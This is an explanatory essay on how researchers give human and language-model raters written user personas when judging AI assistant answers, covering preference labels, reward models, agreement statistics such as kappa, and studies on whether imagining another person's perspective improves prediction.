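# Assigning User Personas to Human and Language-Model Raters of AI Assistant Responses

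## What it means to rate an answer as someone else

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Developers improve and compare assistants partly by collecting ratings of their answers. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads one answer, or two answers to the same question, and records a judgment. The rater is usually a stranger to the person who asked, so developers and researchers often provide a short description of a user, such as a first-time investor or a 50-year-old nurse, and tell the rater to judge as that user would. This practice assumes that a role-played rating matches the one the real user would have given.

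### How preference labels come about

Much of what people ask of an assistant, such as a letter of condolence, has no correct answer to check against, so developers rely on comparisons. People find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. An annotator sees a prompt (the user's question or request) with two answers and marks a preference, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers also collect scores or a thumbs up or down for single answers, but they mostly train on comparisons. They usually record only which answer was preferred and discard how strongly. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a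 label for the preferred one.

From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a single number r. The standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of choosing A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developer fits the model by adjusting the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. The formula has no term for who was choosing, so if 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the fitted model scores A about 0.4 points higher and training pushes the assistant towards A for everybody. The *Lecture 8* slides for Lambert's RLHF Book list the annotator's psychology and culture among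 the things mixed into that single score.

Developers also use these comparisons for testing, counting how often one assistant's answers beat another's. On Arena, a public comparison site, visitors choose the better answer themselves. But according to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, illustrates how they work. The team took prompts from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT and generated new answers with 17 other models. Three to five annotators then judged each pair of answers, without input from the people who had written the prompts. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers.

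This is partly for convenience, since the people in an old chat log are hard to find again. Another argument for keeping asker and rater separate is that askers may reward an answer for agreeing with them. Lambert lists a related open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman: should the person who writes the prompt label the answers at all?

Wang and colleagues also filtered the labels. For each pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed best, and they dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This is sensible quality control, but it can't distinguish a pair that someone misread from one on which beginners and specialists want different things, so it drops both.

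### Personas, and what people want from them

A persona is a written description of a user (traits, knowledge, goals, circumstances) given to a rater who is asked to judge as that user would. A first-person rating is a user's own rating of an answer meant for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants marked which of two answers they would prefer to receive. A proxy rating is given by another person or a model on behalf of a described user. A model judge is a language model prompted to score answers or to choose the better of two. An unconditioned judge is a model judge that is given no description of the user.

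Personas are older than language models. Marketing departments were the first to use them to describe typical customers, and the software designer Alan Cooper popularised the technique in product design with his 1999 book, *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper had noticed that designers often have only a vague sense of their users and may plan for people like themselves. *Personas*, a paper from the early 2000s by John Pruitt and Jonathan Grudin, describes how teams at Microsoft used large market studies to create three to six characters, such as Patrick Blakeman, a small-business owner. The teams linked each character's traits to the supporting data, then visited real users who fitted the outline to check the details. They also produced what were effectively proxy ratings, scoring every planned feature for each persona from −1 (confuses, annoys or harms) to +2 and weighting the scores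 by the persona's share of the market. Pruitt and Grudin warned that, at worst, teams could use personas to replace the study of actual users.

Researchers who work with language models have mostly kept using personas but have been less careful about basing them on real people. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas represented anyone in particular.

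A persona gives the rater context that the bare prompt lacks. A request to explain a blood test, for example, reads differently once the rater knows that a haematologist wrote it. Personas also promise more variety than the available raters have among themselves. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes a set of seven instructions for a model judge, among them a technical specialist, a safety advocate and an everyday user with fourfold weight, so that one model can stand in for a varied group. Using models in this way could also save money, since Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, proposed model judges with personas as a scalable substitute where first-person data do not exist, while still calling for more first-person data. Wang and colleagues were more cautious, writing in May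 2025 that they knew of no evidence on how well models that role-play specialist annotators compare with human specialists, and that the leading laboratories were still hiring the humans.

### Three different instructions

In practice, "judge as this user would" describes at least three different tasks given to raters, and often no one points out that they differ.

The as-if instruction is "rate as if you were this person". Outside annotators for *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) assessed other people's conversations "as if they were the users", and *Judging with Confidence* includes an everyday-user prompt for a verdict from the perspective of "a regular person, not an expert". The rater takes on the role but relies on their own reactions, so their taste still affects the rating.

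The prediction instruction is "predict which answer this person would choose". Dong and colleagues gave their model judges a user profile and asked for the response "that the user would most likely prefer". Because this is a forecast, the rater may use any evidence, including statistics about similar people, and should account for mistakes the user would make.

Under the benefit instruction, the rater says which answer serves the user better, and may choose one the user would not. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six annotators read a persona, a coding prompt and two responses, then judge which response better served the persona. The instructions explicitly ruled out correctness as the criterion.

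An invented example shows how much these can differ. Someone asks, "When I type the part number 00417, my spreadsheet changes it to 417. How do I stop this?" Answer A is a single line telling the user to set the column's format to text and retype the numbers. Answer B gives the same fix, then explains how spreadsheets automatically assign data types to cells, and warns that the zeros will vanish again whenever the user opens a supplier's file in the ordinary way. The novice is a shop assistant in their first week with spreadsheets, who has to load a supplier's parts list tomorrow. The expert is an accountant who has used spreadsheets daily for twenty years.

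| Described user | As if you were this person | Predict this person's choice | Which serves this person better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A: the long answer looks daunting | A: beginners tend to take the quick fix | B: without the warning, tomorrow's file spoils the stock list |
| Expert | B: an expert would surely want the full account | A: busy accountants skip what they already know | A: the rest of B is old news to an accountant |

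No rater in the table was careless. For the novice, the benefit label differs from the other two. For the expert, the as-if label differs, because the rater is not an accountant and relied on an idea of what experts are like. The correct answer is whatever the actual shop assistant or accountant would pick, and none of the six labels records that.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because relatives often have to answer for patients who cannot. Its ethics of proxy decisions separates substituted judgment (choose what the patient would have chosen) from best interests (choose what is good for the patient). *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* argues that the two must be able to diverge, because if the best decision always had to be the one the person would have made, best interests would be the same as substituted judgment. Questionnaires on health and care similarly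 distinguish answering as the patient would from giving one's own view of the patient. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* describes a form that asks for both in side-by-side columns. One carer explained the difference using laundry that an older woman would say was fine and didn't need washing, but that the carer thought reeked. Some respondents found the two columns confusing, and four of the first thirteen filled in the opening question incorrectly.

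The wording also appears to affect the ratings. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies rated the same person's quality of life. The gap between the two ratings averaged 0.25 standard deviations when proxies answered as they thought the patient would, and 0.53 when they gave their own view. Only two of the studies used both wordings, so this largely compares different studies of different families, which may explain some of the difference between these averages. The finding also doesn't apply neatly to the three instructions above. The health literature groups "if you were the patient" with "what would the patient answer", so it doesn't separate the as-if and prediction instructions, and judging how someone is doing is related to, but different from, judging what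 would serve them.

Raters may not do what the instruction asks. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy reporting in health*, reviewed 12 studies of family and other carers and could not establish whether the proxies had kept to the perspective they were supposed to take. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of people deciding for a patient gave more thought to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences, although US physicians largely hold that preferences should come first. Raters' own wishes can also influence their answers. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, had 153 people in relationships make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and separately predict what the partner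 would decide. The predictions resembled the participants' own decisions.

Product designers have also mixed predicting what a user would like with judging what would benefit them. On the scoring table that Pruitt and Grudin describe, a feature earns the top mark, +2, if the persona loves it or if it does something wonderful for the persona "even if they don't realize it". Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether a +2 was a prediction or a judgment of benefit.

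### Agreement with the user's own rating

The natural way to test a proxy rating is to compare it with the person's own rating. In medicine, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* draws on 16 studies, with 19,526 paired responses, in which patients chose treatments in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates independently predicted those choices. Dong and colleagues similarly scored model judges and paid crowd workers against real users' recorded answers.

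Percent agreement is the share of cases in which proxy and user give the same label. It needs a reference point, because a coin toss between two answers already agrees with the user half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, builds the reference point in. Take 100 preference pairs with these counts:

| | Proxy chooses A | Proxy chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses A | 50 | 10 |
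| User chooses B | 20 | 20 |

Proxy and user agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so agreement is 0.70. The user chose A 60% of the time and the proxy 70%. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would both have landed on A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of cases and both on B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which makes 0.54 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was available beyond chance:

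κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A proxy who always answered A would agree with this user 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0. For scales with several steps, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. If one answer is plainly worse, everybody rejects it, so a proxy can agree closely with the user without using the persona. Dong and colleagues suspected that this was true of many pairs in one of their datasets. A fair test therefore compares the proxy with a judge that rates the same pairs without the persona, and credits the persona only with the agreement beyond what that judge achieves.

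Proxies could all agree with one another because they share the same mistaken picture of the novice, so agreement among proxies differs from agreement with the person they represent. Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, but it measures agreement among annotators after outlying annotations and pairs with large disagreements were removed. *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* explains that ordinary reliability statistics assume independent observers of the same information, whereas a patient and a caregiver rate different experiences, one from inside and one from outside.

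Under the benefit instruction, a rater who disagrees with the user isn't necessarily wrong, because the shop assistant may pick A but be better off with B. The test still applies if someone presents these labels as what users prefer.

First-person ratings are also inconsistent, so Dong and colleagues are too generous in treating them as ground truth and "therefore always accurate". When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. Suppose each person has a stable preference and, on any given day, marks it correctly with probability q. Two sessions then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a match rate of 68% gives q = 0.8. This is a rough estimate from very few people, but it suggests that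 even a proxy who knew the user's stable preference perfectly would agree with a single recorded choice only about 80% of the time.

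## What goes into the description of the user

A rater who has never met the user has only the description to work from. Some descriptions are a single phrase, such as "a novice". Others take hours to compile. For *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026), Venkit, Li and colleagues had 124 people in the US answer 141 questions each about their background, habits, values, personality, work, creativity and life story. Most researchers use much less detail. In the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, personas mostly consisted of a few sociodemographic attributes, and the papers often didn't make clear which task and population the personas were for. *MetaPersona* (2026) also notes that researchers often use default attributes instead of choosing them deliberately.

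### Kinds of content

How a fact about the user can help a rater depends on the question. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked AI assistants questions such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. The table uses invented details to show how seven kinds of content might help someone rate an answer to that question.

| Content | Example | What it could tell the rater |
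|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Woman, 61, lives in Ohio | Her age hints at how long an investment has to grow; her gender says very little |
| Expertise | Has never bought a share | Whether the answer should explain what an index fund is |
| Goal | Wants to buy a flat in two years | Whether advice to lock money away for decades is any use |
| Circumstances | Owes $15,000 on a credit card, irregular income | Whether it is risky to suggest investing first |
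| Stated preferences | Likes short answers with one clear recommendation | Which of two sound answers the user would pick |
| Values | Objects to earning interest on religious grounds | Whether a suggestion to buy bonds is acceptable |
| History | Sold everything in a panic when prices last fell | Whether the answer needs a stronger warning about losses |

Demographics usually help because raters can use them to guess other details in the table. A rater who knows that the user is 61 may infer that she is close to retirement, that she will soon need the money, and that an answer recommending shares is therefore risky. Any of these inferences could be wrong, and a rater who already knew when she needed the money would learn little from her age.

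The coding personas in *From Feelings to Metrics* are a good example of a structured template. Each has a short self-description and a set of weights, from 1 to 5, for seven qualities of an answer. The Beginner Student, for instance, is an undergraduate who knows a little Python from statistics courses and needs code that is "very clear and well-explained". The Advanced Developer prefers efficient solutions with little guidance. Their weights are:

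| Quality of the answer | Beginner Student | Advanced Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Workflow fit | 2 | 5 |
| Anthropomorphism (sounding human) | 5 | 1 |
| Context awareness | 4 | 4 |
| Persona consistency | 4 | 4 |
| Style | 1 | 1 |
| Cognitive load | 1 | 1 |

If only one of two answers contains working code, that answer wins. Otherwise a model judge picks the better answer on each quality, and the software adds up the weights of the qualities each answer wins. Suppose the code in both answers works, A is clearer and sounds more human, B is better on workflow fit, style and cognitive load, and they tie on the rest. A then wins 10 to 4 for the student, and B wins 7 to 4 for the developer, even though the judge's verdicts on the individual qualities are the same for both users.

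The template makes it easy to see why a rating changed, but the researchers chose the weights themselves. They gave cognitive load (how mentally taxing an answer is) the lowest weight even for the beginner, which seems odd for someone who needs things explained well, and real students might disagree with it. The researchers also published a tool that builds such profiles from a user's posts or survey answers. It leaves a field blank when the source doesn't support an entry, so that the judge doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

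### Persona sparsity and explained variance

Persona sparsity occurs when a description contains too little relevant information to predict the user's preference. Dong and colleagues, who introduced the term in this sense, give the example of a doctor, whose profession is little help in predicting what they like to drink. Even a long persona can be sparse for a particular question.

In their results, GPT-4's accuracy varied widely with what the profile contained. In a dataset of Reddit posts, where one of the two candidate answers openly matched something in the profile, GPT-4 picked the right answer 95% of the time. In a dataset of people's written reactions to mostly distressing news articles, where the profiles contained demographics and personality scores, it was right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

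Researchers can use explained variance, or R², to estimate how informative a description is before asking anyone to role-play. Suppose a thousand people score the same email for politeness, and a researcher groups them by age and education. If the groups' average scores are far apart and people within each group agree, the grouping explains most of the variance and R² is close to 1. R² is 0 if every group has the same average.

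*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how much of the variance in individual annotations persona variables explain. It used ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same tweets, posts or emails for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The persona variables were mostly demographics, with attitudes or behaviour in a few datasets. The paper's summary gives a range of 1.4% to 10.6% for the variance they explained, although its table lists only 0.5% for one dataset. The text explained up to about 70%, and neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%. Persona variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, so descriptions can be very informative when the question is closely tied to them.

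These percentages slightly understate how much personas explain, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which any rater can see. A persona only has to explain why people disagree about the same text. Once the variance due to the text is removed, Hu and Collier's figures imply that persona variables explained roughly 1% to 15% of that disagreement.

It's possible to turn this into a rough ceiling on accuracy. Take a pair of answers on which users are evenly split, so that a rater without a description is right half the time. If the description explains a share R² of the variance in their choices, the best accuracy that anyone can reach from it is

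(1 + √R²) / 2

To see why, suppose the description sorts users into two equal groups, one choosing A with probability ½ + d and the other with probability ½ − d. A rater who always picks the majority choice of the user's group is right with probability ½ + d. The variance of an even two-way choice is ¼, and the difference between the groups accounts for d² of it, so R² = 4d² and d = √R² / 2. No other way of spreading the same R² over users gives a higher accuracy.

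The ceiling is 55% with an R² of 1%, 69% with an R² of 15%, and 92% with the 72% for voting. The same limits apply to human and model raters, since neither can get more information from the description than it contains. The ceiling doesn't apply to pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same answer.

These numbers are only a rough guide. None of the ten datasets contained ratings of an assistant's answers, and most used scales rather than choices between two texts. The regression also ignored combinations of persona variables, and Hu and Collier themselves call it a weak baseline, so a more capable rater could in principle beat it, though the models they tested in 2024 did not. On survey questions, one of the best models captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, and where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none.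 Some of the unexplained variance may also come from people's inconsistency, which no description could predict.

### Estimates since 2024

Later work also finds that demographics explain little. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that labels for English and Spanish tweets depended less on annotators' demographics than on the tweets' content. *Who and What?* (2026) used two statistical models to look for annotator characteristics that reliably affect labels. Of those it tested, including age and gender, the only one with a reliable effect by itself in both models was how much people care about harm to others, as measured by a questionnaire on moral intuitions.

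Roughly 40% of the effects that held up in *Who and What?* were combinations of specific text features and annotator characteristics. A trait that is irrelevant to most texts has a small average effect, even if it determines the ratings of a few. A description can therefore be very informative for some items despite a low R² across the dataset, as in Hu and Collier's result.

Venkit and colleagues measured whether demographically similar people answer a whole questionnaire similarly. The correlation was 0.13, so demographic similarity explained less than 2% of the variance in how alike two people's answers were. This isn't directly comparable with Hu and Collier's figures for single annotations, but it is just as discouraging for predicting individuals from demographics.

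They then gave GPT-4o different parts of each participant's profile and had it answer 72 multiple-choice questions as that person. It matched the participant's exact answer this often:

| Content of the persona | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No persona | 20% |
| Demographics only | 35% |
| Demographics, traits, life narrative and social behaviour | 40% |
| Traits and life narrative, without demographics | 40% |

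Demographics were clearly better than no description in this study, and Venkit and colleagues somewhat undersell that by calling them a bottleneck. But demographics added nothing once the model had the person's traits and life narrative. Used alone, they also overstated the link between demographic similarity and similar answers, which was twice as strong among the demographics-only personas as among the real participants. The questions were about habits and values rather than the quality of answers, so the percentages themselves wouldn't carry over to preference labels.

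### Which facts are missing

A rater learns little from age and gender, and would need to know other traits. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators identify such traits for 289 scenes from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*. In each scene, one character asks another a question with a limited set of possible answers, such as "Would you marry me?" Placeholders replaced the names, so that annotators couldn't rely on remembering the show. The annotators knew the answering character's age, gender and relationship to the person asking, and listed up to five unknown traits that would most influence the choice.

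After the team merged the lists, there were on average 3.5 missing traits per question:

| Kind of trait | Share of missing traits |
|---|---|
| Personality | 28.9% |
| Relationship | 25.2% |
| Taste | 19.3% |
| Beliefs | 14.3% |
| Attributes such as income or occupation | 6.0% |
| Goals | 4.2% |
| Past experience | 2.3% |

Relationship came second even though the annotators already knew what it was, presumably because they couldn't tell from "co-worker" how much two people trust each other. So a description can cover the right topic and still omit the detail that matters.

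The exact shares probably don't apply to assistants. Situations like marriage proposals rarely come up in conversations with a chatbot, and I expect the user's skill and goals to matter more for a question about spreadsheets than they do in a sitcom.

The annotators also disagreed about which traits they needed to know. On average, 59% of the traits one annotator needed overlapped with the others'. Su and colleagues didn't test whether supplying the missing traits makes predictions more accurate.

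Language models picked different traits from the human annotators. Relationship made up only 5% of the traits GPT-4.1 named. Attributes made up 40% of the traits Llama 3.1 70B named, compared with 6% for the annotators. Developers who let a model decide what goes into a persona may therefore get different content from what people would choose.

### Circumstances and the safety of advice

Kempermann and colleagues give the clearest example of a user description changing ratings. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and finance questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health, education and social network.

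OpenAI's o3, a language model, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without the user's profile. The assistants saw only the question. Without the profile, answers scored about 5, or "safe". With it, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, scores for health advice dropped by up to a point and scores for financial advice barely changed. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose, reaching 5.8 for GPT-5's financial advice.

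In one of their examples, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the assistant recommends a moderate calorie deficit and losing at most one to two pounds a week. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. The two sets of instructions in *Safe for Whom?* also differ in more than the profile. With the profile, o3 could give top marks for safeguards only if they addressed all of the user's constraints, which is hard for an assistant that has not been told any of them. One passage describes the ends of the scale in opposite ways in the two versions. The comparison between users avoids these differences because o3 had the same instructions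 for all of them. The gap there is just as large, with GPT-5's health advice scoring 5.4 for users with low vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability.

Users could also describe their circumstances in the prompt, which would let the assistant adapt its answer. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what matters for safe advice or ordinary users' rankings of what they would be likely to disclose. The two rankings largely agreed, and the choice between them made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable users, the added facts raised the score from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score o3 gave without the profile. An evaluator therefore needs the profile even when users share a fair amount about themselves.

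These scores are proxy ratings given under the benefit instruction. No real user in any of these situations rated the advice, and the 17-year-old might well have liked the answer.

### Content that bears on the answer

The anorexia example suggests testing each line in a persona by asking whether the rater can point to something in the answer that the line makes wrong, useless or incomplete. Circumstances, goals and expertise often pass this test. A history of anorexia, for example, makes the calorie advice dangerous, and a rater can explain this to someone who disagrees. Stated preferences also pass, but the rater is then mostly checking whether the answer follows an instruction. If a researcher invented the preference, even a correct check provides no evidence about real users.

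Personality and values are harder to use. Su and colleagues' annotators often thought these attributes would decide a choice, and *Who and What?* found a reliable effect for one moral value. But a rater who knows that the user is introverted still has to guess which of two explanations of a tax form the user would prefer. Knowing the user's past choices between similar answers would leave less to guess.

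Demographics mostly lead raters to guess, unless the question makes them relevant, as age is to retirement savings. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the opinions of language models playing Korean citizens with a survey of real people. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. In the 39 comparisons where the real gap exceeded five points, they matched it 14 times and reversed it 19 times. The models evidently associated different opinions with different groups, but the direction of those differences was no more accurate than chance.

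*Personas Are Not People* (2026) makes a more general objection to fixed descriptions. Which part of someone's identity matters, such as being a parent, depends on the situation, so no profile written in advance, however detailed, can capture how a person's responses differ from what is typical of their group. The proof relies on two assumptions that may hold only roughly. The objection is also less serious for rating a single answer than for simulating a person across many situations, because whoever writes the description can read the prompt first and choose relevant facts. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) similarly gives evaluators follow-up questions that an underspecified query leaves open, along with answers. Those answers are synthetic, so they fit the query but may not describe the person who asked it.

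## How people rate when told to answer as a described user

A description with all the right facts helps only if the rater can work out how that person would react. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional support, and the coding study *From Feelings to Metrics* both explain in detail how they had people do this. Neither compared the ratings with a real user's, so their results mostly concern how well raters agree with one another.

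### Staying in character

In EMPA, a language model plays a person in distress, a chatbot tries to support them, and another model scores the chatbot's replies. The team wanted to know whether the scores reflected what a person would feel, so they ran a small pilot in which human annotators acted as "persona proxies". The procedure was as follows:

1. The annotator studied a persona card, which described someone's main concern, traits and state of mind, until they could respond consistently as that person.
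2. They read the conversation in character, asking "Would I, as this persona, feel understood and supported?" They were not to ask whether a reply was objectively reasonable.
3. They scored each turn on whether the reply picked up on what the person had left unsaid, whether it felt emotionally attuned and accepting, and whether it moved from sympathy to concrete help.

The card can completely change a rating. Lin Xiaoyue, a character in the benchmark, has left her job and staked her savings on getting into a degree course because she wants to become an investigative journalist. Her parents stress the risks, and she is afraid that people will brush off her commitment by telling her it's fine if she doesn't get in. Many annotators rating as themselves would find that remark kind, but in character they should mark down a response that includes it.

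Zhang and colleagues report substantial disagreement between annotators, but don't give agreement figures or the number of annotators for the pilot, though their acknowledgements thank six people for annotation and human evaluation. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unfamiliar personas. Annotators couldn't react convincingly as an elite climber, a person with a rare disease or someone with profound self-loathing, and fell back on stereotypes. Their own values, taste in language and mood also affected their scores, and their individual standards drifted over time.

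This explanation is plausible, but disagreement alone doesn't establish it. The team also points out that one person may find a reply comforting that another finds patronising. If six real applicants in Lin Xiaoyue's position would disagree about a reply, six good proxies should disagree too. To tell bad role-play from real differences, the team would have needed ratings from people who match each persona, and it considered collecting these rarely realistic at scale.

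They therefore tested the automatic score without treating the proxy ratings as ground truth. They took 251 replies that suited the persona, reversed some of the persona's needs, and checked whether the score fell. It did in 72.5% of cases. This confirms that the scoring takes the persona into account, but a judge that relied on stereotypes could pass the same test.

### Judging fit to a persona

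*From Feelings to Metrics* asked annotators which answer served a persona better, without asking them to role-play it. The personas were a novice who wants detailed explanations and an advanced developer who wants concise answers. Six graduate student volunteers each spent about an hour on 12 comparisons, for 72 judgments in total. For each pair of answers, they marked a winner or a tie on seven qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit, then gave an overall preference and their confidence in it. All six rated the same two of the 32 items, and two annotators rated each of the rest.

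Some prompts came straight from a benchmark, such as a one-sentence request for a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. For others, a model had rewritten the prompt to suit the persona. The beginner's version of that request is a long paragraph asking for, among other things, code to copy into a notebook cell by cell, a short explanation before each block and a few small experiments to try. Agreement on the overall preference depended heavily on the type of prompt:

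| Who is compared | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 94.4% (κ = 0.80) | 40.0% (κ = −0.17) |
| An annotator and a model judge | 89.5% (κ = 0.78) | 50.0% (κ = −0.06) |
| Two model judges | 90.9% (κ = 0.81) | 100% (κ = 1.00) |

The high agreement on original prompts is partly due to how the researchers chose the items. Three model judges first rated 1,196 candidates, and the researchers dropped those with very long answers or too much disagreement among the judges about the winner. As a result, the annotators probably never saw many of the pairs that people would disagree on most.

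The personas also made the task easier by stating what the user likes. Annotators agreed 98% of the time on which answer had the more suitable tone and style, but only 55% of the time across all seven qualities, counting ties. If one persona calls for detailed explanations and the other for concise answers, annotators can often choose between two answers by seeing which explains more. Although their agreement is good evidence that they can follow a description, it is weak evidence of what actual novices want.

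Annotators disagreed more often than they agreed on the personalised prompts, but this result is very fragile. The published counts imply that it comes from 24 comparisons between pairs of annotators, and 15 of those involve a single item that all six rated.

The interviews afterwards are more informative. Annotators called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several said they skimmed long answers and relied on rules of thumb. They also struggled to judge whether an answer met technical requests they wouldn't make themselves or didn't fully understand, such as one for a particular complexity analysis (an estimate of how a program's running time grows with its input). The researchers recommend larger samples, shorter answers and annotators closer to the target users. I would add a comparison group without a persona.

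### Whether imagining another person helps

The EMPA pilot was based on the assumption that annotators would rate more like someone if they put themselves in that person's place. Most people seem to share this assumption. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018) described experiments on this question to 336 online workers, 68% expected participants who took the other person's perspective to be more accurate than those given no such instruction, and 16% expected them to be less accurate.

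The paper then reports 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants mostly judged strangers from photographs or short videos. Their tasks were to identify emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told another to adopt the pictured person's perspective "as if you were that person". The perspective takers tried harder and took longer, but on average their accuracy was 0.26 standard deviations lower. The drop wasn't consistent across experiments, and the instruction helped in one test of fake smiles, but there was no sign of a general benefit.

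People can infer little from photographs of strangers, so the next nine experiments used pairs who knew something about each other. Romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation, predicted each other's ratings of activities, films, jokes, videos, art or opinions. In one experiment, business students acted out a performance review instead. The instructions often resembled what a persona rater might receive, asking people to consider their partner's personality, background and tastes and imagine what the partner would like. Perspective takers' predictions were 0.16 standard deviations further from their partners' real answers than other participants' predictions were. Two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference.

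Two of the experiments with couples also compared instructions similar to the as-if and prediction instructions. Some participants imagined how they would feel if they were their partner. Others focused on what their partner thinks, or on what their partner had said and done. The as-if group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Perspective taking did make people rely less on their own point of view, as intended. Some participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants who took the girl's perspective thought it less likely that she would first look in the red container. But people's own point of view is often a good guide to what others think. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences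 more accurately by giving their own.

Setting aside their own reactions helps raters only if they have a better guide to the user's preferences, and trying harder to imagine the user doesn't give them new information. Suppose a rater's own choices would match the user's on 70 out of 100 pairs. If the rater instead follows an idea of what 50-year-old nurses like, and that idea is right on 60 pairs, ten fewer labels match the user's choices, even though the ratings look more tailored.

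The effect on confidence is less clear. According to the paper's summary, perspective taking occasionally made people more confident. On average, though, it slightly lowered confidence in the first 15 experiments and had no reliable effect in the next nine. In those nine, participants greatly overestimated their accuracy whether or not they took the other person's perspective.

### Asking the user, or going through the same thing

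In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. A control group used whatever strategy they thought best.

| Preparation | Exact matches out of 20 | Average error in points | Exact matches they thought they had |
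|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 1.21 and 1.15 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

Asking works, as expected, but people who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the survey's designers had chosen statements on which people's answers are unrelated. Personas have the same limitation. Knowing what a user thinks of one kind of answer helps predict what they think of another only to the extent that real users' preferences for the two are correlated.

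Participants also had little idea how well they had done. Their estimates of how many exact matches they had correlated with the actual number at only 0.15, which isn't reliably different from zero. Developers should therefore be wary of giving more weight to raters who say they are confident.

People can also learn how someone else reacts to a situation by going through it themselves. In the five experiments in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They were substantially more accurate when they looked at the pictures than when they read the stranger's facial expressions. But they overestimated how much a face reveals and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing.

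This is compatible with the results on perspective taking, because looking at the pictures gives people new information. A rater who compares two answers already has part of this advantage, since they read the same text as the user, but they are not in the user's situation.

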